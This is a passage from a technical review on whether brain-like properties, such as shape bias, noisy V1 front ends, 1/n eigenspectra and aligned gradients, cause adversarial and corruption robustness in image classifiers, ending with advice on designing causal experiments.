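| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape choices but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Compared with training on stylised images alone, training on edge maps first nearly doubled the number of shape choices and lowered accuracy on corrupted images by six points. Training on the blended images gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images, with fewer shape choices than training on any other altered images.

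Mummadi and colleagues compared the networks by number of shape choices. By that measure, the rank correlation between shape preference and corruption accuracy across the six networks is −0.14. Using the ratio of shape to texture choices changes the order, because the network trained on stylised photographs almost never chose texture. The correlation is then 0.26, which is still weak, and the edge-map network still clearly prefers shape without being robust.

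A second test of shape preference gave similar results. Mummadi and colleagues cut photographs into 16 squares and shuffled them, which disrupts the overall shape but keeps local texture. The edge-map network classified 28% of the shuffled photographs correctly, the network trained on stylised photographs 36%, and one trained on ordinary photographs 42%. By this measure, the edge-map network depended most on the arrangement of the whole object.

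Training on edge maps was a sufficiency test. It produced a preference for shape by other means, but did not produce robustness. Training on the blended images was close to a blocking test because it kept the variety of styles but weakened the shape preference, and it still gave the full gain in robustness. However, the network trained on these images still made twice as many shape choices as the baseline, so shape could have contributed a little.

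Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylised training is strong data augmentation and that the shape preference is "only a byproduct". They attribute robustness to varied images that still look fairly natural. Two other results support this. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as paintings, and blends with too much or too little of the original photograph worked less well.

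The main pattern also held for 200 categories and for other architectures. In a ResNet-50, edge maps raised the number of shape choices from 65 to 164 out of 400, while accuracy on corrupted images fell from 58% to 52%.

Another experiment suggests how a by-product like this could arise. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs, froze its filters and adjusted only the scale and shift of its normalisation layers, which control how strongly each feature counts. Adjusting them on stylised photographs raised the number of shape choices from 63 to 130 out of 400. Adjusting them on blurred photographs raised accuracy on blurred images from 43% to 77%. The ordinary network already had features for shape and others that survive blur, but gave them little weight. Stylised training could increase the weight of both kinds without one depending on the other.

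### Robustness to style and robustness to noise

If robustness depends mainly on the training images, its relationship with shape preference should vary with the augmentation used in training. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained a separate ResNet-50 with each of 39 augmentations, such as rotation, added noise and simulated weather. They tested the networks on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets contained images in a changed style, such as sketches or silhouettes, and twelve contained images with noise, blur or other damage.

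Networks with a stronger shape preference usually did better on the style sets and worse on the noise sets. But in the experiments with stylised photographs, shape preference and robustness to noise had risen together. If a preference for shape generally made networks robust, its relationship with noise robustness would not reverse in this way. The most effective augmentation overall was darkening the images, and the third most effective was shifting them sideways.

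Shape bias is related to robustness to style changes partly because the two measurements overlap. The cue-conflict images that Golpayegani and colleagues used to calculate shape bias are also one of the five style sets. Most of the other sets remove or replace texture, so a network that prefers shape will almost inevitably do better on them. This overlap doesn't affect the fall in robustness to noise.

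### Shape preference and adversarial attacks

These experiments all concern corruptions, whereas the gains from neural guidance are gains in adversarial robustness. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, compared shape preference with resistance to PGD attacks in ResNet-34s. Their main method uses an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and therefore captures edges better than textures. A "teacher" network learned from event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs. A second network then learned to classify the ordinary photographs while matching the teacher's predictions. The comparison networks included one with a teacher trained on edge maps:

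| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on sketches | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.21 | 23.7% | 6.2 |
| Random noise | 0.26 | 25.4% | 11.5 |
| Edge-map teacher | 0.27 | 27.9% | 7.5 |
| Event-camera teacher | 0.38 | 28.1% | 8.9 |
| Stylised and ordinary photographs | 0.43 | 30.8% | 6.5 |
| Adversarial training | 0.57 | 21.3% | 24.1 |

The last column is the area under the accuracy curve for attacks of up to 1/255, on a different scale from the robust AUC of Shao and colleagues. Stylised training doubled shape bias but hardly changed adversarial robustness, while training on random noise nearly doubled robustness with little change in shape bias. Even so, shape bias and robustness have a rank correlation of 0.49 across these six networks, which would look like a moderate link in a survey of them.

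The gain from the event-camera teacher also depended on the training recipe. When Kihara and colleagues trained both networks for longer and with stronger augmentation, the baseline averaged 16.7% accuracy under PGD and the event-taught network 16.3%. The event-taught network was still better at recognising sketches. These results cover only weak attacks and one training run per network, but they are evidence against the idea that a stronger shape preference reliably increases adversarial robustness.

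Adversarial training produced the highest shape bias in the table and the lowest accuracy on sketches, which contain almost nothing but shape. Kim and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They found that many cue-conflict images are hard to interpret. When 88 people identified shapes and textures in such images, their agreement about the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

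Kim and colleagues therefore built a test that shows clean shape images and clean texture images separately. For each image it records the rank r of the correct category among all the network's guesses, and averages the inverse ranks:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

If the correct categories of three images rank first, second and fourth, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. Separate averages for shape and texture show whether a network has become more sensitive to one cue or less sensitive to the other. In 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s, shape preference increased strongly on the cue-conflict test but did not change significantly on the new test. The usual evidence that robust networks prefer shape may therefore partly reflect how the cue-conflict test works.

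### Guided networks

Shao and colleagues tested the neurally guided networks on style-transfer images made from their 50 ImageNet categories. Unguided networks mostly chose texture. Guided networks chose shape more often, and those guided by late brain regions did so most, although networks guided by V2 chose shape less often than those guided by V1. The weight-decay networks were about as smooth as the guided ones but chose shape less often than networks guided by late regions, so smoothness alone doesn't explain this preference.

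It is unclear whether shape preference contributes to the guided networks' robustness because, as with the correlation with frequency, nobody changed it separately. Shao and colleagues suggest that the preference may emerge from smoother, better separated representations. Their images are also open to Kim and colleagues' criticisms, so part of the measured shift could reflect weaker recognition of texture.

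### Steering with language and with penalties

Researchers can shift shape preference without retraining in vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested prompts that asked for either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. The prompts changed the answers systematically, but the study concludes that they did not fundamentally change which cue the models relied on. Asking for texture had a larger effect than asking for shape, probably because the models already favoured shape under neutral prompts. Prompting has the advantage of leaving the weights and training images unchanged, but it is a weak manipulation if the model still processes the image in much the same way.

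*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that using language to guide training also shifts vision networks markedly towards shape. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) instead adds frequency-based and contrastive terms to the training loss, which improved robustness to image corruption, according to *ODF-Net* (2026). Contrastive terms reward a network for representing different versions of an image alike, which could make it more robust whether or not it uses shape. Like stylised training, these methods change too much at once to isolate the effect of shape.

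### Did the experiments impose the right kind of shape?

Mummadi and colleagues' conclusion depends on edge maps producing the kind of shape preference that could make a network robust. People can recognise an object from its overall form, even when parts of its outline are missing. A network trained on edge maps may learn to rely on thin local lines instead. Golpayegani and colleagues object that edge maps give a network little useful information about shape when something partly hides the object. (They also say that the 2021 study tested few corruptions, but it covered all 15 in ImageNet-C, including snow and fog.)

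Kim and colleagues' analysis of the cue-conflict test strengthens this objection. Across many networks, those that were better at naming the shape in these images were also better at recognizing edge drawings, but not silhouettes, which show only the overall outline. A network can therefore score well on the test without using overall form as people do.

Kihara and colleagues' data suggest that stylised training has the same limitation. It raised accuracy on edge maps from 11% to 26%, but on silhouettes only from 3.3% to 5.4%. The task had 1,000 categories, and many objects have similar outlines, so even people would find it hard. In the easier 16-category test by Geirhos and colleagues, people recognised silhouettes much better than ordinary networks did.

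Relying on edges can also create weaknesses that hide a benefit of using shape. Under fine-grained noise, the network with the edge-map teacher lost 35.5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 29.6 for the ordinary network. The event-taught network did worse than the baseline under heavy pixelation, which breaks up contours. A network that used overall form might avoid these problems.

The shuffling test is some evidence against the objection, because the edge-map network's performance fell the most of the three when the images lost their overall arrangement. But shuffling also cuts through contours and creates false edges between the squares, which could impair a network that relies on local lines.

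If the objection holds, human-like shape processing could still make networks robust, but the original evidence still wouldn't support that claim. If stylised training doesn't produce human-like shape processing either, the robustness it brings can't be due to that kind of processing.

To support the objection, researchers would need two networks trained on equally varied images, only one of which learns to recognise objects by their overall form. They would have to confirm this difference with silhouettes or another test that doesn't use style transfer. If the network that uses overall form were more robust to noise and adversarial attacks, and became more robust as it used form more, the by-product explanation would no longer be enough. Researchers could get an early indication by applying Kim and colleagues' test to the networks from the 2021 study. If the edge-map network were no more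 sensitive to shape than the baseline, its lack of robustness would be weak evidence about whether using shape improves robustness.

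## Has imposing any other brain-like property made models robust?

Researchers have imposed several other brain-like traits on networks, and some improved adversarial robustness. The traits concern how a network arranges its activity, how noisy that activity is, or what its gradients look like. The gains vary widely, and some of the traits are so close to robustness itself that it is hard to call them a cause of it.

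### Compact categories

When Shao and colleagues steered networks towards coarse image structure, the networks' geometry hardly became more brain-like, so brain-like geometry is an obvious candidate for what they lacked. The main geometric theory is about categories. Photographs of cats evoke a cloud of activity patterns in a brain region or network layer, and neuroscientists call this cloud the category's manifold. If the clouds for cats and dogs are compact and far apart, a small change to a photograph of a cat is unlikely to move its pattern into the dog cloud.

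Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, describe a set of measures for such clouds. The radius R is the size of a manifold, and the dimension D is roughly the number of independent directions in which it extends. Together they give its width:

width = R · √D

A manifold with a radius of 2 and a dimension of 9 has a width of 6. If its radius falls to 1.5 and its dimension to 4, its width halves to 3. Two manifolds are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them, which is easier when both are narrow. Capacity is the largest number of manifolds that flat boundaries can separate, divided by the number of units. At a capacity of 0.1, a layer of 500 units can separate about 50 categories.

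Shao, Zhou and Beck (2025), in a talk at the Vision Sciences Society, applied measures of this kind to human fMRI data. From early to late stages of the ventral stream, category manifolds shrank in radius, lost dimensions and became easier to separate. Neurally guided networks inherited these properties, which predicted how robust the networks were. As with spatial frequency, this was only a correlation, so the researchers also imposed the properties through manifold guidance, which trains a network to match the brain's category manifolds without requiring it to match the brain's response to each image.

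Manifold guidance made networks more robust. In the 2025 revision of their guidance study, Shao and colleagues report that it was "sufficient to qualitatively reproduce" the rise in robustness from early to late brain regions. It did better than frequency steering, but "qualitatively" refers to the pattern across regions, not the size of the gain. They attribute robust vision only "in part" to more separable manifolds.

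The targets still came from the brain, so the network may have learned more from them than compactness, such as which categories lie close together. A stricter test would train a network to form equally compact categories without any brain data. If that network were just as robust, compactness would be enough to produce the robustness.

Compact categories may not make a network brain-like, either. At the same meeting, Colin Conwell and Michael Bonner compared 21 measures of manifold geometry across more than 1,200 networks. The best predictor of similarity to human visual cortex, ahead of capacity and effective dimension, was a signal-to-noise ratio that earlier work had linked to learning categories from a few examples. Conwell and Bonner suggest that the ventral stream works more like a store of features than an ideal classifier.

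### A simulated V1

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) also began with a correlation. Across 30 networks, those that better predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 kept more of their accuracy under weak attacks (r = 0.85). Without the three adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.73. The researchers then built a model of V1 into a network, which let them remove the V1 model's parts one at a time.

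This model serves as a front end, replacing the first layers of an ordinary network. Its filters respond to small patches of grating whose sizes, orientations and spatial frequencies are based on measurements of primate V1. Half of its units imitate simple cells, which respond only if the bars of the grating fall in the right place, and the other half imitate complex cells, which respond wherever the bars fall. Each unit then receives random noise with a variance equal to its activity, to imitate the variability of real neurons. The front end's settings are fixed, and the layers after it learn from ImageNet as usual.

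The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attacks had ℓ∞ limits between 0.25/255 and 1/255, or comparable limits under two other norms:

| Network | Clean images | Attacked images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| ResNet-50 with V1 front end | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |

Against these weak attacks, the front end protected the network about as well as adversarial training and reduced accuracy on clean images much less. Noise can mask gradients, so the researchers averaged the gradient over ten random draws of the noise at every step of the attack. More steps made the attack stronger, and large enough perturbations reduced accuracy to zero, as expected if the gradients are informative.

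Most of the gain depended on the noise. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 of the 34.7 percentage points that the front end had added, while removing any other part lowered it by at most 4.5 points. Choosing the filters' settings evenly from the biological range, instead of matching the mix found in primates, did not reduce accuracy under attack. Removing the filters for frequencies above about 16 cpi reduced it by 3.8 points, although the low-frequency hypothesis predicts a gain. But clean accuracy also fell by 4.7 points, which could account for this loss.

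The noise produced only part of the effect. The complete front end improved average accuracy on attacked and corrupted images by 18 points. The front end without noise improved it by about 3.4 points, and adding noise to an ordinary network improved it by less than 9 points. At least five of the 18 points therefore came from combining the two.

Noise could protect a network just by disrupting the attack. To check this, the researchers trained a network with noise and switched the noise off during the attack and the test. The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness, so training with noise must have made the later layers' representations of images more robust.

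The front end predicted V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, but its robustness differed greatly. So the V1 score, which correlated with robustness across the 30 networks, can't explain why this network was robust. A researcher who relied on the score would have missed the noise, which contributed most to robustness.

Dapello, Feather and colleagues used the manifold measures to find out how the noise helps. They made 50 slightly perturbed versions of each of 100 photographs and tracked, layer by layer, the cloud of activity that each photograph's versions produced. Each cloud stayed about the same width in an adversarially trained network, but in the noisy network the clouds grew wider, and those of different photographs became entangled at the noisy layer.

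The noisy network is robust for a different reason. Noise already spreads its responses to a single unaltered photograph over a wide cloud, and the later layers have learned to produce the same output throughout that cloud. A small adversarial perturbation shifts the response to somewhere within it. More noise increases the overlap between responses to clean and attacked images, but it also makes different photographs harder to tell apart, which explains why robustness comes with some loss of clean accuracy.

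A network can therefore be robust without keeping its response to each image stable. The exact form of biological noise doesn't seem to matter either, since noise of constant strength worked about as well as noise that grew with a unit's activity. Noise had similar effects in networks that recognise spoken words.

To improve robustness to corrupted images, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) later extended the front end to include the visual processing that happens before signals reach the cortex (*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*).

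### The 1/n spectrum

Another property of V1 is its eigenspectrum, which measures how its activity varies across images. Researchers record neurons' responses to thousands of photographs and find the direction in which the activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. The variances along these directions, listed in order, are the eigenspectrum. In 2019, Carsen Stringer and others recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex and found that the variance in the nth direction was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the tenth direction had about a tenth of the variance of the first.

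Stringer and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to connect this with robustness. If the variance falls more slowly than a certain limit, which is close to 1/n for complex inputs, the activity cannot change smoothly with the image. Tiny changes to the image could then produce large changes in activity. If the variance falls much faster, the activity can represent fewer differences between images. A 1/n spectrum may therefore be a good compromise.

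Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, imposed this spectrum on networks that classify handwritten digits. They added a penalty to the training loss for each hidden layer:

R = (β/N) Σₙ [ (λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1) ]

Here λₙ is the actual variance in direction n, γₙ is the target variance, N is the number of units and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum starts at the tenth direction because the mouse data follow the rule only from about there. The bracket equals 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 if a variance is 50% above its target, but only 0.25 if it is 50% below. Because the penalty is greater above the target, training mainly discourages variances that fall too slowly from one direction to the next.

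In a network with one hidden layer, the penalty produced the intended spectrum and made the network clearly more robust to FGSM and PGD attacks. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, imposing the spectrum on the last layer alone did not improve robustness, but imposing it on all three did. In a small convolutional network, imposing it on the last layer was enough to improve robustness.

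The researchers also did the reverse, flattening the spectrum of a middle layer so that all directions had equal variance. This made the fully connected network easier to fool, and restoring the 1/n spectrum in the last layer did not fix it. The spectrum of one layer, even the last, is therefore not enough to predict a network's robustness.

These experiments are good evidence that the spectrum can influence robustness, at least in small networks and on an easy task. But Nassar and colleagues also trained other networks with a more direct method, a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which makes the loss change slowly when the image changes. These networks were more robust to attacks than those with the imposed spectrum, and their activity didn't follow 1/n, so a 1/n spectrum isn't necessary for robustness.

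Results from larger networks are only correlational. Kong and colleagues found that adversarially robust networks match the spectrum of macaque V1 better than ordinary ones do, and proposed penalising slow decay during training. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) compares ordinary training with a method that trains each layer separately and uses no brain data. It attributes the weaker robustness of ordinarily trained networks to a spectrum that decays too slowly.

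The spectrum also doesn't show what the directions represent. One network's main direction might separate animals from vehicles, while another's separates bright photographs from dark ones. In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) show that how well a network predicts brain activity depends on both the variances and the directions. They found that adversarial training brings the directions closer to those of early visual cortex. A network with the right variances in the wrong directions would avoid Nassar and colleagues' penalty but still represent images quite differently from a brain.

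### Gradients that make sense to people

Suppose someone changes a photograph of a cat step by step to make a network more confident that it shows a dog. With an ordinary network, the result looks like a grainy cat, while with an adversarially trained network, recognisable parts of a dog appear. Researchers say the adversarially trained network has perceptually aligned gradients, because the changes that most affect its output are ones that people find meaningful.

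Perceptually aligned gradients at first looked like a by-product of robust training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which uses random noise instead of adversarial images. The gradients therefore don't depend on one training method, which is what we would expect if robustness produces them.

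Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the opposite direction. They trained networks on unaltered images with the loss

L = L_class + λ Σₖ [ 1 − cos(∇ₓf(x)ₖ, g(x, k)) ]

where L_class is the usual classification loss, f(x)ₖ is the network's score for category k, and g(x, k) is a target direction in which the image x should change to look more like k. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a gradient of (3, 4) and a target of (4, 3), it is 24/25, so the penalty is only 0.04. Making both vectors ten times longer would not alter it, so the penalty acts on the direction of the gradient and not on its size.

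Taking the target directions from a robust network would have made the experiment circular, so Ganz and colleagues used simple substitutes, such as the difference between the image and the average photograph of category k. They also took directions from diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise.

Networks trained this way were much more robust than ordinary ones and about as robust as adversarially trained ones. Among them, those with better-aligned gradients were more robust. When Ganz and colleagues added the same penalty to two forms of adversarial training, robustness improved by up to 2.24% against the kind of attack used in training and by up to 5.25% against other attacks. This is one of the largest effects of any human-like trait. The check that training had produced the trait was less exact, because the field had no numerical measure of perceptual alignment and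 the researchers had to judge it by looking at altered images.

A simple calculation suggests why the effect is so large. Suppose a network's score for "dog" has to rise by Δ between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, and the gradient g is the same all along the straight line between them. If the line has length d and the gradient lies at an angle θ to it, then

Δ = ‖g‖ · d · cos θ

With Δ = 10 and d = 20, a perfectly aligned gradient has a length of 0.5. If cos θ is only 0.05, the gradient must have a length of 10, twenty times as steep, to produce the same difference in scores. An attacker who follows that gradient can change the score twenty times as fast. Real networks aren't linear, so the relation is looser in practice, but aligning a gradient with the difference between two categories still tends to remove the steepness that attacks exploit.

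### Straight paths through natural videos

As an object moves across a video, the pixels change in a complicated way, so the frames trace a strongly curved path in the space of pixel values. According to a 2019 study by Olivier Hénaff and others, human perception straightens such paths, which could make it easier to predict what comes next. The curvature at each frame is the angle between the step into it and the step out of it. If a representation moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 0), the curvature at the middle frame is 0°. If it ends at (1, 1) instead, the curvature is 90°.

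Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, measured straightness in many existing networks but did not impose it. Ordinary image classifiers made the paths more curved than they were in the pixels. Adversarially trained classifiers mostly made them straighter, and among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened the paths more were also more accurate under attack.

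Networks designed to withstand corruptions did not straighten the videos' paths, so straightness does not accompany every kind of robustness. Brain-like components don't guarantee it either, since V1-like filters straightened the paths in early layers but later layers often curved them again. These results suggest that adversarial training produces straightness, but they don't show whether straightness would protect a network.

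*Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences* imposes straightness by using it as the training objective. This 2024 study found that a network trained this way on videos of moving digits encoded the digits' position, size and orientation. When the frames were in random order, the same objective taught the network little. This control shows that straightening depends on real motion, but it doesn't test whether attacks can disrupt the representation.

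### Neighbouring units with similar jobs

In the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons tend to respond to similar things. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, imposed such a layout on small networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. They arranged one layer's units in an 11 × 11 grid and penalised differences between neighbours' incoming weights in one version and between their activity in the other.

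The experiment was well controlled. The researchers tested two penalties, one encouraging similar incoming weights and the other similar activity. They trained ten networks at each of six strengths of each penalty, and ten more with the same architecture but no penalty. The networks with similar weights were more robust to noisy images and to damage to their weights than either other group. Both penalties encourage a brain-like layout, so the layout alone can't explain the benefit. Similar incoming weights are a more likely cause.

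These tests used random noise, not adversarial attacks. Braun and colleagues' analysis of simple networks showed that robustness to damaged weights is a separate property. Mayukh Deb and others presented TopoNets, a larger family of topographic networks, at the Vision Sciences Society meeting. TopoNets predicted brain activity better and tolerated the removal of connections, but neither result shows whether they resist adversarial attacks.

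### The gap in dimension

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation for adversarial examples. For each category, they consider the set of all possible images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. For the category "cat", this set includes a vast number of noise patterns that a person would not call cats. If the set fills nearly all of image space, any photograph of something else will be close to an image in it.

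To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident enough. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples fill:

dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λs are the variances of the samples in different directions. Three equal variances give a dimension of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

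A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The set of images that an ordinary network accepted as members of a category had a dimension of about 3,060. Natural photographs of a category had a dimension of about 10 by the same measure and about 20 by another. The gap was also large in CLIP, where the images that matched a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as those that matched "a photo of a bedroom".

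Salvatore and colleagues support the explanation with a simplified model in which the accepted images form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, in image space. As the ellipsoid gains dimensions, its expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, however, moves it a squared distance of only about 3. The model therefore explains why a set with more dimensions is closer to a random image, but not why it is close enough for an attacker to reach.

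The evidence from real networks is a correlation. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional sets of accepted images, and those sets were farther from random noise. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had a dimension of about 250. A few of these networks' lowest-dimensional categories produced recognisable samples, such as horses and dogs. But none of the networks was trained to reduce the dimension, so the reduction could be a by-product of robust training and not a cause of the robustness.

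Two features of the method may also strengthen the correlation. First, robust networks are generally less confident, typically 60 to 70% on natural images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. A 90% threshold is therefore much stricter for a robust network, which alone could shrink its set of accepted images. Second, the samples start as random noise, which varies in nearly every direction. If an ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change, its samples are still almost pure noise and must have a high dimension. The measured dimension and the distance from noise therefore partly measure the same thing.

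Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks cannot become fully robust unless this dimension falls to a human-like level. Researchers could test this by lowering the dimension directly and seeing whether robustness improves, or by training a network adversarially while keeping the dimension high.

The geometric studies also measure the dimension of different things. Manifold guidance concerns the activity that natural photographs of one category evoke inside a network. Nassar and colleagues' spectrum describes hidden activity across all categories, and imposing it raised the effective dimension of that activity and improved robustness. Salvatore and colleagues measure the dimension of the images themselves. The three results can therefore all be true, but success with one kind of dimension is not evidence for the others.

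### Cause or redescription?

The experiments used different images, attacks and networks, so the sizes of their effects are not directly comparable:

| Trait | Imposed or observed | Main comparison | Result for adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's category manifolds | Imposed | Guidance from early and late regions | Improved, most with late regions |
| V1 front end with noise | Imposed | Parts removed one at a time, noise alone | 16% → 51% under weak attacks |
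| 1/n spectrum | Imposed | Ordinary training, gradient penalty | Improved on digits, but less than with the gradient penalty |
| Aligned gradients | Imposed | Ordinary and adversarial training | Close to adversarial training |
| Straight paths | Mostly observed | Other kinds of robust network | Straighter after adversarial training |
| Topographic layout | Imposed | Same network without the penalty | Not the property tested |
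| Low-dimensional categories | Observed | 18 networks | Correlated with robustness |

A large effect is less informative if the trait is nearly the same thing as robustness. For example, a penalty on the gradient makes the loss change slowly as the input changes, which is almost the definition of adversarial robustness. Such a penalty helps build robust networks, but it doesn't explain what makes a brain, or a network trained to imitate one, so stable.

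Aligned gradients are a less obvious case. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) explains them by robustness to changes that make an image unnatural. Natural images occupy only a small part of image space, and most small changes lead out of it. If a network ignores those changes, its gradient can only point towards other natural images, so it will look meaningful to people. On this account, aligned gradients and robustness to unnatural changes are the same property described in two ways. A network trained to have one would also have the other, as Ganz and colleagues found, but neither would cause the other.

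The same problem affects some uses of manifold geometry. Dapello, Feather and colleagues found that the capacity of a network's last layer under attack closely tracked its accuracy under attack. This is unsurprising, because a classifier gets attacked images right when their categories remain separable. Manifold guidance is more informative. Its targets describe activity evoked by natural photographs and contain no information about attacks, so the gain in robustness did not follow from how the trait was defined.

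Smoothness near the data is also nearly the same thing as robustness, but it can't fully explain why neural guidance makes networks more robust. Shao and colleagues found that guided networks withstood transfer attacks better than equally smooth networks did.

The noisy V1 front end is the clearest case of a mechanism. The noise is a distinct component that researchers can describe without mentioning attacks, remove, or switch off after training. The analysis of overlapping clouds also explains how the noise keeps a perturbation from changing the network's answer. But the front end's success only partly supports the idea that resembling the brain makes a network robust, because the noise did not need its biological form and did not improve the network's match to V1.

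## How should an experiment separate a cause from a by-product?

Shao and colleagues tested whether a shift in frequency preference makes an ordinary network robust, but not whether a guided network needs that shift. To answer both questions, a researcher has to compare four kinds of network: those with neural guidance and those without, each with and without the shift. Training them is straightforward, but it is harder to make sure that they differ only in those two ways. Research on other traits offers useful examples of how to do this.

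### Turning one trait up and down

One such trait is class selectivity, or how much more strongly a unit responds to one category than to the others. A unit that responds mainly to cats seems to explain how a network recognises cats, so many researchers assumed that such units matter. They usually tested this by switching off single units in a trained network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that this test shows only what happens when a network loses a unit it learned to use, not whether it had to learn such units at all. They add that switching off one unit may change nothing if other units do the same job.

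They therefore changed selectivity during training. They scored each unit as

S = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average response to its preferred category and μ_rest its average response to all the others. A unit that responds with 6 to cats and 2 to everything else scores 4/8 = 0.5. The training loss was

L = L_class − α · S_mean

where S_mean is the average selectivity across the network. A positive α raises selectivity and a negative α lowers it.

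Leavitt and Morcos named three possible outcomes of lowering selectivity. Accuracy should rise if selectivity is harmful, fall if the network needs it, and stay the same if it is irrelevant. The blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives the reason for setting up a test this way: data that agree with a claim are evidence for it only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. For frequency steering, the predictions should include numbers, because otherwise both sides can claim a "modest" gain as support. A researcher might decide in advance that the shift is a major cause if it produces at least half of the guided networks' gain, and a minor one if it produces less than a fifth.

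The results also show why one dose is not enough. In a ResNet-18 trained on small ImageNet photographs, setting α to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to its original level. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy below that level. A researcher who had tried only α = −3 would have concluded that selectivity makes no difference. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest dose tested, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

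Leavitt and Morcos also checked that they had really lowered selectivity. A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading its response to cats over many units, so that no single unit is selective but a weighted sum of them still is. They searched for the most selective weighted sums and found that the penalty made these less selective too.

*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) used the same penalty to study robustness. Lowering selectivity raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, but made the network easier to fool with FGSM and PGD attacks. An experimenter therefore has to report robustness to corruption and robustness to attacks separately, because a combined score could hide both effects.

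They then tested the opposite causal direction. Training on varied, altered images, which improves corruption robustness, lowered selectivity, while adversarial training raised it. Selectivity and robustness therefore influence each other. A frequency experiment needs the same check, because adversarial training also changes which frequencies a network relies on.

### Measuring and matching the shift

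In the steering study, the frequency profile and the robustness score both come from attacks, so an experimenter should confirm the shift with critical band masking, which doesn't use attacks. In this test, all the networks should classify the same photographs.

The steered networks should also shift about as far as the guided ones. Shao and colleagues scrambled at least 30% of the training images in every condition, and their low-frequency networks shifted further than the guided ones. Scrambling 5 or 10% might come closer. An exact match is unlikely, but two doses that produce shifts on either side of the guided network's are enough. Suppose a guided network shifts by 2 units and gains 10 points of robustness, while steered networks that shift by 1 and 3 units gain 2 and 4 points. A steered network that shifted by 2 units would then gain about 3 points, or 30% of the guided network's gain.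 This estimate assumes only that robustness changes steadily between two nearby doses, not that it is proportional to the shift over the whole range.

The shift also has to match in every frequency band where guidance changes the profile, because a network with only one of these changes tests only part of the frequency explanation.

### Side effects

Steering can affect robustness in ways unrelated to frequency preference. Phase scrambling, for example, exposes a network to damaged photographs. A placebo condition can measure this effect. The researcher scrambles the same share of images and a similar amount of their structure, but picks the gratings at random from all frequencies, then confirms that the profile hasn't changed. If the placebo networks score 17, the baseline 20 and the steered networks 21 (invented scores), the damage lowers the score by about 3 points, and the shift may raise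 it by 4 points instead of 1.

A second steering method with different side effects is another safeguard. A gradient penalty, like the one Chan and colleagues used to favour low frequencies, could steer the model without damaged photographs. If scrambling and the penalty produce the same gain in robustness for the same shift, the shift is probably the cause. If the gains differ, at least one method also affects robustness in some other way, as the comparison of edge maps with stylised photographs showed for shape preference.

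A gradient penalty could also mask gradients, so the researcher should design an attack for each kind of network. The tests should include attacks restricted to coarse changes, attacks computed on other networks and searches that use no gradients. PGD needs enough steps. Leavitt and Morcos used PGD with a limit of 16/255, or about 0.063, and a step size of 0.0001. Starting from the original photograph, this attack needs about 630 steps to reach the limit, and a shorter one tests robustness only to smaller changes. They showed how accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, so readers can judge whether more steps would have lowered it further.

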